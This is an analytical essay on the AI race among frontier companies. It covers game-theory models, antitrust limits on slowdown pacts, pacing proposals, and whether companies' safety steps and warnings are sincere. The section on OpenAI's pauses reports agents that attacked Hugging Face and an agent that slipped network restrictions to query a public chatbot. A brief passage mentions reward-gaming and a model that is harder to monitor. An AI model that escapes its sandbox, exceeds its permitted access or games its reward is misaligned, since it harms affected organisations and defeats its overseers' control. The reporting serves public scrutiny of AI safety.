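A company that slows down alone bears the whole commercial cost, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer world. Executives who fear AI would therefore have a reason to keep building it even without leases to pay. Some also argue on moral grounds that if their company stopped, someone less careful would lead.

### "Someone less careful will lead"

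This argument depends on four claims: rivals are close behind, they are less careful, leading gives a company influence over the others, and taking part doesn't itself speed up the race.

The best-supported claim is that rivals are close. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He also thinks they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China (reported in Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months, even though the United States has roughly seven times China's computing power. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, another American company would probably match its best models within months.

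But rivals may be close partly because the leaders keep advancing. In July, Anthropic complained that Chinese companies were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, training their models on the answers of better ones (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The next day, Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, described the Chinese company Moonshot AI as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If distillation explains much of this progress, the followers would slow down once they had no better model to copy. They would still reach the point where the leader stopped, but going further would take them longer than the present gap suggests.

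There is less evidence that rivals are less careful. Aguirre (2025) observes in *Keep the Future Human* that each participant in the race believes it will be the best steward of the power AI brings. If Anthropic and OpenAI each keep going because they believe the other is less careful, at least one of them is mistaken. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was worse than anything Amodei reports at Anthropic, but a handful of incidents isn't enough to rank the companies.

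Amodei worries about what authoritarian states would do with AI, as well as about accidents. A government could keep AI carefully under control and still use it to oppress people. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. And if AI became powerful enough to outweigh those, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

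Leading probably gives a company influence, since researchers want to work there and legislators want to hear from it. But Amodei says in a footnote to his November essay that a company can also influence others when it is behind, though less powerfully. A company could therefore let a competitor release the most capable model and still set an example.

The claim that taking part doesn't speed up the race is the weakest, because Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. Suppose a disaster is 10 percent likely if a careful company leads and 16 percent likely if its rival does. If the careful company stays in the race and has an even chance of leading, the risk is 13 percent. But if its presence makes everyone hurry and adds 4 points whoever wins, the risk rises to 17 percent, which is higher than if the company had stayed out. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so an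 executive who wants to take part can easily choose numbers that justify it.

### Two companies that would both prefer to wait

Two companies can both end up building a more powerful AI model even if they agree about the danger. Suppose they share a market worth 100. If neither builds or both build, each gets 50. If only one builds, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Each company that builds also adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would cost each company 1,000. Each company therefore loses 20 on average (2 percent of 1,000) if one builds, and 40 if both do.

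| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets −10, B gets 70 |
| A builds | A gets 70, B gets −10 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If company B holds back, company A gets 70 by building and 50 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 10 by building and −10 by holding back. Building makes A better off by 20 whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both build and get 10 each, although both would have got 50 by holding back. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or wrong about the danger. Game theorists call it a prisoner's dilemma.

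A builder takes 40 of the market from its rival but loses only 20 from its own share of the added risk. It ignores the 20 that its rival loses from that risk, and all the harm a disaster would do to the public.

The result changes if a disaster would cost each company more than 2,000. The 2 percentage points of risk that a company adds by building then cost it more than the 40 it gains. Each company therefore does better by holding back even if the other builds, so "our rivals will do it anyway" is no longer a good reason to build. The same is true if a disaster still costs 1,000 but the companies believe that each builder adds more than 4 percentage points of risk.

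An executive who gives a high p(doom) may still have reason to go on building, because she weighs only the risk that one more builder adds, which can be much smaller than the total. Someone who thinks disaster is 25 percent likely may also think that her own company adds only half a percentage point. Shareholders also can't lose more than their company is worth, so if it is worth 1,500, they can't lose 2,000, however much a disaster harms everyone else.

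The companies may also disagree about the danger. If A thinks each builder adds 5 points of risk and B thinks each adds 2, A will hold back while B builds alone and takes 90 percent of the market. This is the outcome people fear when they say that someone less careful will lead. But by its own estimate, A is right to hold back, because it expects to lose 40 if B builds alone and 50 if both build.

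A rule could help both companies. If a government imposed a fine of more than 20 for building, both would hold back and get 50 instead of 10, so a company can sincerely ask for regulation while it continues to build. If inspectors caught only half of the violations, the fine would have to be more than 40. The companies could also hold back without a government if they faced the same choice with every new model, because each could hold back for as long as the other did. That works only if each can quickly find out when the other starts building.

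The example leaves out the good that AI might do. If the market grew from 100 to more than 180 when both companies built, each would get more than 50 after subtracting 40 for the risk, and both would prefer that both build.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

In the example, companies either build or hold back. Real companies can also choose how carefully to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models that choice mathematically.

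In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

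Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

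*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams (*n*) and their hostility to each other (*e*). It falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. When μ = 2, giving up all safety helps a team as much as an increase in ability equal to half the full range. The chances of disaster are then as follows.

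| Teams | Hostility | Nobody's ability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's ability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams increases the danger in the other comparisons here, but can slightly reduce the danger when each team knows only its own ability. In that case, only the weak teams gamble, and if ability matters enough, extra teams make a weak team less likely to win. With μ = 4 and hostility at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

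A surprising finding is that teams take less care when they know each other's abilities. The strongest team's safety level then depends only on its lead over the runner-up. When teams are fully hostile to each other, a team that leads by 0.1 chooses a safety level of just 0.1, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. Teams that don't know their rivals' abilities are safer because they have no known narrow lead to defend.

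This result is uncomfortable for AI companies, which are a few months apart and publish comparisons of their models. It also complicates the case for transparency, since an agreement to limit capability requires companies to reveal how capable their models are. But in the paper's model, this knowledge is harmful because teams are free to respond by cutting their precautions. A binding minimum safety standard would take away much of that freedom.

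Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge that their model is simplified. Teams' knowledge could be uncertain, their hostility could vary, and the race could unfold over time instead of going straight to equilibrium. They recommend agreements between teams but don't model them. In the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race*, a reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model and pointed out that developers also need some safety for their products to work in the real world. If precautions help to sell a product, taking them is less of a disadvantage than the model assumes.

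The model also has only one race with one winner, while real companies release one AI system after another and survive being overtaken. No team in the model can drop out, and the public, which would suffer most in a disaster, doesn't appear. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, and the findings on rivalry and narrow leads are more useful because they don't depend on the exact numbers.

### The race to the top

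Amodei responds to these models by arguing that companies can also compete to be careful. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and writes that the term doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that competitors can adopt them, and its risk analyses so that the public can better oversee the industry. Amodei says that customers, the media and job candidates sometimes reward responsible practices. In the two-company example, holding back would become the better choice if it brought a company customers and talent worth more than 20.

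One promising case is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them without waiting for anyone else. In a later accord, the White House and AI companies advocated similar steps across the industry. Anthropic's example may have helped, but government pressure may have too, and evaluators cost a company much less than delaying a model.

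The race to the top seems to work less well on speed, which the companies compete on. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve its successors. On its own, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Amodei says that even a limited delay prevents the company from immediately using a new model to develop the next one, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors.

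Critics reply that competitors copy a company's speed as well as its caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to lead on safety, and that this induces others to race on both speed and safety. He considers even Anthropic's own practices "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think raising others to that standard makes up for the acceleration. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its competitors a false idea of what recruits value.

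In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would force competitors to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. That is a reason to let others write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad. If the most careful company already follows a good practice, any law requiring it will help that company.

### Can companies legally agree to slow down?

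AI companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma could agree to slow down together, but Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids competitors to conspire to restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly looks much like an agreement to keep prices high.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. They want an injunction and three times their losses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow waiver from competition law for some safety conversations. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day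 the company's policy chief confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. According to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they also argue that slower progress could harm people who pay for AI subscriptions. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

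The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is anything that keeps competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), written from a different political direction, also rejects the request and calls it "a ruse" in its subtitle.

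Most of the competition-law experts featured in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose an exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the authorities. For example, the Department of Justice can review a plan in advance and say whether it intends to challenge it. One expert said industries have a long history of using safety as cover for standards that stifled competition. Another doubted that the law lets courts weigh safety against lost competition at all. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would endanger the public.

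Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over an antitrust waiver suggests. This is most plausible for sharing test methods or warning each other about security flaws, because companies can do both and still compete. Agreeing on when to train or release the next model is much riskier under antitrust law, but that is the kind of agreement that would solve the dilemma.

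### Three proposals for a common limit

A government can impose the same limit on every company without the companies having to agree with one another. It must first decide what to limit, and Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability gets developed in a given jurisdiction. Proposals from Amodei, OpenAI and the British government would do this in very different ways or don't specify a method.

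| Proposal | Who verifies | Who enforces | Does competition law permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's federal law | Government agencies or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside each company | The government, which could block training, internal use and release | Yes, because the law would impose the limits |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Not specified | Not specified | Doubtful as a private agreement; yes if a law imposed them |
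| Britain's G20 compact | Independent checks, with details to be negotiated | National governments | Yes between governments; companies would need national laws to follow |

Amodei's proposal is the most complete. Besides the waiting period, it would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed.

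A single company two months ahead could lose its lead by waiting 60 to 90 days. If every American company waited, none would fall behind another by waiting, and the wait would still be shorter than the American lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a rule requiring this wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts, and they assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

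Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it is far too short. He believes making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, so the United States would need a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate a deal, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei hopes a year or two would greatly reduce the risk. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is, which can't be determined from a model of a race.

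Verification would be difficult in practice. Officials would have to decide whether a new model is "significantly" more capable than the last, and whether an engineer who asks it to fix some code is making the next model safer or more powerful. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because companies could pay them several times as much to change sides. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf was writing in September about Anthropic's voluntary scheme. Amodei's November proposal would make evaluators compulsory, which answers part of the objection, but the law would still have to settle who pays them.

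OpenAI's proposal is less detailed. Its first limit on capability would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. According to Constantin, OpenAI hasn't said where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar gap in the regulatory framework that OpenAI published in June, which gave far more detail on how federal law should override state laws than on how to measure capability or who would assess it.

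OpenAI suggests measuring models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A shared measure would make a limit easier to check, but companies could stay within a perplexity limit and still make their models more powerful through reinforcement learning, which Anthropic used to make the Claude models that Kaplan compared more powerful.

Britain's plan is the loosest and potentially the widest. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could reach developers that an American law can't. But the G20 has no inspectors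 or courts, so each government would have to enforce any common standard at home.

Governments could check a limit on computing power more easily than a limit on a model's abilities. Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computing used to train and run AI, backed by security features in the chips. Only a handful of companies make these chips, so governments could enforce the caps through those companies. Lifland also prefers to cap the computing that goes into AI research, rather than block models that pass a capability threshold. But as algorithms improved, governments would have to lower the caps repeatedly to hold AI at the same level.

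## Have companies acted as if they believed the warnings?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models, and Anthropic delayed training its next one by at least six weeks. These steps set the companies back by weeks rather than months. In the same year, Anthropic withdrew a promise that could have forced it to stop, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and both companies kept releasing stronger models.

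One way to judge this record is to ask whether a step made the company give up money, time or freedom, and whether outsiders can check it. If a costly delay counts in a company's favour, withdrawing a promise should count against it, because doing so gives the company more freedom.

### OpenAI's pauses

According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and late that month it stopped training for two weeks to improve its security. On 20 September, while OpenAI was testing another agent on a search task without internet access, the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. By 25 September, the company had again stopped training its most capable models and had also stopped running them internally.

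OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, after barring internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The second pause therefore lasted six to eleven days. Customers couldn't yet use the models involved, so OpenAI lost research time but little immediate revenue.

OpenAI also had strong reasons to pause that were unrelated to extinction. It has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so it has to worry about lawsuits and regulators. Its pause is therefore weaker evidence that it believes in extinction risk than it would have been without the breach.

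Outsiders can check more than usual about the September escape, because OpenAI published a technical report on it and the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research examined the company's internal systems. On 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed, the evaluators said they had found several new vulnerabilities. These may have been unrelated to the gap OpenAI had closed, but they suggest that the company resumed training before its defences were sound.

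OpenAI had also slowed down one model, Astra. On 7 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* confirmed on 18 August that Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by 15 September, when Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, described concerns that the model was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. The release came less than six weeks after the warning, and outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay without knowing OpenAI's original schedule.

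### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company also postponed some product launches.

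This looks more like precaution than OpenAI's pauses do, though luck may explain part of the difference. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay gives up half its lead. The delay is also long compared with the roughly two months between major releases at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI had followed GPT-6 Astra with version 6.2 by late November.

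But pretraining is only one stage of development, and lately it hasn't been the most important. The three Claude models that Kaplan compared were almost equal after pretraining, and their scores rose because of reinforcement learning. Anthropic can spend the six weeks using the same chips for reinforcement learning on the models it already has. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage as usual. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would tempt someone inside to expose it. That is reasonable, but it depends on an employee taking a large personal risk.

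Anthropic's other new restraint is a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research that aims to make later models more capable. Researchers can keep using the old model during the wait, so it delays their work by much less than two weeks. If the new model would make research 20 percent faster, they would do 14 days' work during the wait instead of 16.8, and could make up the missing 2.8 days' work in a little over two days with the new model. If the new model would double the pace of research, the delay would be a full week. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants the law to require, would delay research by ten days in the first case and thirty in the second.

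| Step | Length | Compared with a two-month release cycle | What outsiders have to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks | About a quarter | OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI's second pause | 6 to 11 days | 10 to 18 percent | OpenAI's technical report and outside tests of its security |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | About 70 percent | Amodei's statement |
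| Anthropic's wait after each frontier model | 14 days, for capability research only | About a quarter at most | Amodei's statement |

OpenAI may also have delayed a model. Deutscher (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that Altman and Brockman described a similar step with OpenAI's next flagship model. Landymore (2026) mentions only that Altman pointed to the September pause, in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. If both articles refer to that pause, OpenAI has given up about three and a half weeks in total, and was largely forced to do so.

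### Letting outsiders in

Most of these claims would be easier to believe if someone independent could check them. In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), and in November Amodei wrote that the company had begun working with them. These evaluators could see when a training run starts and which model the researchers are using. The arrangement costs Anthropic little money, but the company gives up some freedom because it becomes harder to break a commitment quietly.

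Anthropic heavily redacted METR's October assessment, which limits what the public can learn from it. Some of that secrecy is legitimate, because research methods are valuable and competitors read these reports. But when an evaluator sees everything and can publish little, outsiders have to trust its verdict without being able to check most of the evidence.

### How much do companies spend on safety?

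No frontier AI company regularly publishes a breakdown of how much of its staff, spending or computing power goes to safety. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising the risks, but gave no number. Huang estimated that laboratories put about 20 percent of their effort into safety evaluation, but he was guessing as an outsider.

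OpenAI made the best-known promise to devote a specific share of computing power to safety. In July 2023 it said it would use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to work on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received that much. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk as the company added computing power, because the 20 percent applied only to what it had secured by July 2023.

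After incidents involving its own models in the summer, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. In November it announced that more than 100 additional engineers would move to safety. If the two groups don't overlap, Anthropic's figures add up to at least about 250 people.

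If each transferred engineer costs the company $1 million a year, the transfers cost $250 million a year, about what Anthropic pays Musk's SpaceX for six days of computing. The company probably loses more by giving up the products those engineers would otherwise have built. But "reliability" also covers work that customers would pay for anyway, and the model weights being protected from thieves are the company's most valuable asset. So the company is making a sacrifice, but it is hard to say how much of it is for preventing catastrophe.

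Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, thinks competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would do them too much harm. This is an insider's judgement. Anthropic's proposal to publish how it divides its computing power could help quantify part of the problem, if the figures list safety separately and someone outside the company checks what it counts as safety.

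### Withdrawn promises

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures hadn't kept up with their abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

Judged by what a company gives up, the change counts clearly against Anthropic, because it allowed the company more freedom just as its models were becoming dangerous enough for the promise to matter. Both versions of the policy are public, so the change is easy to check.

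In November Anthropic delayed a model even though no promise required it to. A binding promise would still be useful, especially when the company would rather not keep it. The chief executive who chose to delay can change his mind, and he now has shareholders who may press him to.

The Center for AI Safety organised a statement on 18 November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week. Its main complaint is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

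Like Anthropic, OpenAI has loosened its commitments. In April 2025 it changed its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar protections. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment. Under this policy, OpenAI's standards depend partly on those of its least careful competitor.

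### Fundraising, lobbying and elections

Eleven days before Amodei announced the training delay, Anthropic's shares began trading after the largest initial public offering on record. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the offering raised $81 billion. Safety research also needs chips and salaries, so raising money doesn't by itself contradict the warnings. But investors bought those shares expecting growth, so every later delay will be harder to defend.

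Political spending is a clearer sign of what people want the law to do, and much of it is easy to check in American election filings. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. Fifteen months later, he called for limits on superintelligence that would be difficult to enforce without the kind of law the fund was set up to resist.

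Meta started its own political fund in September 2025 to oppose state regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. It dropped its commitment to pause in the same month. Anthropic's two decisions are consistent if it believes that only rules binding everyone can work, but it gave up its own rule before such rules existed.

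Anthropic's lobbying has been less consistent than its donations. In October Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged a leaked bill that the company had drafted to be stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. The bill would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. A month later Amodei wrote that a federal law should be a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. In 2025 he had also publicly fought an attempt to block state laws without replacing them with federal rules. Anthropic may have changed its mind after the criticism, or the draft may have been an opening position in a negotiation.

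Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. He adds that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways that aren't obvious from outside, so it is risky to give the company credit for every good decision.

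### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to AP, the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

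Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. An AI company has good reason to guard some information, including details of security flaws that its own agents might exploit. It could also use a confidentiality rule selectively against people who embarrass it.

The dismissals matter even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Outsiders depend on evaluators and staff to confirm many of the steps described above, such as a pause in training, because they happen inside the company. If employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, they will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators.

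### Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk's company

The other frontier companies have said less about slowing down, so there are fewer statements to check against their actions. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares them with OpenAI and Anthropic. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's researchers used public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire to collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for preventing existential catastrophe. A panel of independent experts then graded each company.

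Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and Musk's xAI each a D. No company scored above a D for existential safety. The grades predate the Hugging Face breach, the pauses and Anthropic's change of policy, so they serve only as a baseline for judging 2026. They also reflect the priorities of an institute that campaigns on AI risk, although the panel members set the grades.

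Some indicators measure what companies say more than what they do. For one that assesses how companies and their leaders talk about extreme risks, the Future of Life Institute found that DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss such risks in interviews, but the company's official communications rarely mention them. It also found that Meta and its leaders rarely address these risks, and that Musk talks about them but xAI does not. A company could do well on this indicator by talking about danger, without giving anything up.

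DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework twice in 2025, giving more weight to extreme risks such as rogue AI. Outsiders can check a framework when the company publishes the tests that go with it. But that year Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks after making the model available.

Zuckerberg says Meta delayed its Muse agent by several months. If that is accurate, the delay was longer than Anthropic's, but nobody outside Meta knows the original schedule. He gives ordinary commercial reasons for the wait, so a delay does not necessarily prove that a company is afraid.

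Musk's actions have differed most from his words. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and in the same month he incorporated xAI to build them. But in 2024 he supported a California AI safety bill that would have placed obligations on his own company too, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's slowdown without committing to anything, and SpaceX still plans up to $88 billion of capital expenditure this year.

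### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, with President Trump. The title is misleading because the administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains. Amodei writes that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

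The administration added deadlines on 3 December. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. It might still face consequences, because the companies want permits, government contracts and relief from competition law, and the White House has influence over all of them. They therefore have a reason to comply, at least formally, whatever they believe about the danger. Nvidia made the same promises as Anthropic, although Huang calls the idea of AI ending humanity nonsense.

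The deadlines make the promises easy to check. By January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. It will be harder to find out whether the auditor can see unreleased models and publish criticism without losing the contract. A company that already has a safety team gives up almost nothing by agreeing to form one, so how much companies give up under the accord depends mostly on how strict the January standards are and whether they can delay a model.

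## Are the warnings sincere, or are they marketing?

The people at Anthropic and OpenAI who warn about AI probably believe at least the core of what they say. Some of them expressed the same fears before they had anything to sell, and colleagues say they voice them in private too. But a sincere warning can still be good for business, and a company can choose when to give it and what to ask for in return.

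Others besides Jensen Huang suspect ulterior motives. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, Anthropic published a blog post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), critics have long called such warnings "doom marketing", meaning that the company praises its products by calling them dangerously good.

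### Four ways a warning could pay

Sceptics suggest four different purposes, and evidence against one may leave the others untouched.

| Supposed purpose | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising the product's power | Warnings that grow louder once there is something to sell | The same warnings before there was a product; more fear in private than in public |
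| Attracting investors | Extinction features prominently in what the company tells investors | The company plays extinction down to investors and admits to costly faults |
| Getting rules that shut out smaller rivals | Lobbying for rules that only large companies can afford | Lobbying for rules that mainly burden the company itself, or against rules altogether |
| Drawing attention away from present harms | Silence about fraud, job losses and surveillance | Warnings that cover present harms too |

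### What the founders wrote before they had products

In February 2015, ten months before he and others founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI model to advertise at the time. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book-length argument for this fear, had come out the year before, so the view was not strange for someone in Altman's position.

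In June 2015, Altman said that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies", as quoted in Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*. He evidently saw both the danger and the business opportunity from the start. His remarks can't have been advertising for a product, but they could have helped him raise money, because OpenAI began as a non-profit with a safety mission and fear of AI could attract donors and researchers to it.

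In 2016 Amodei and Paul Christiano helped write an influential paper on AI safety (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). The paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is about accidents, such as a cleaning robot that earns its reward by covering up a mess instead of removing it. It says researchers can study such problems without bringing in superintelligence. The paper is good evidence that Amodei cared about AI's faults five years before he co-founded Anthropic, though it does little to show that he expected them to threaten humanity.

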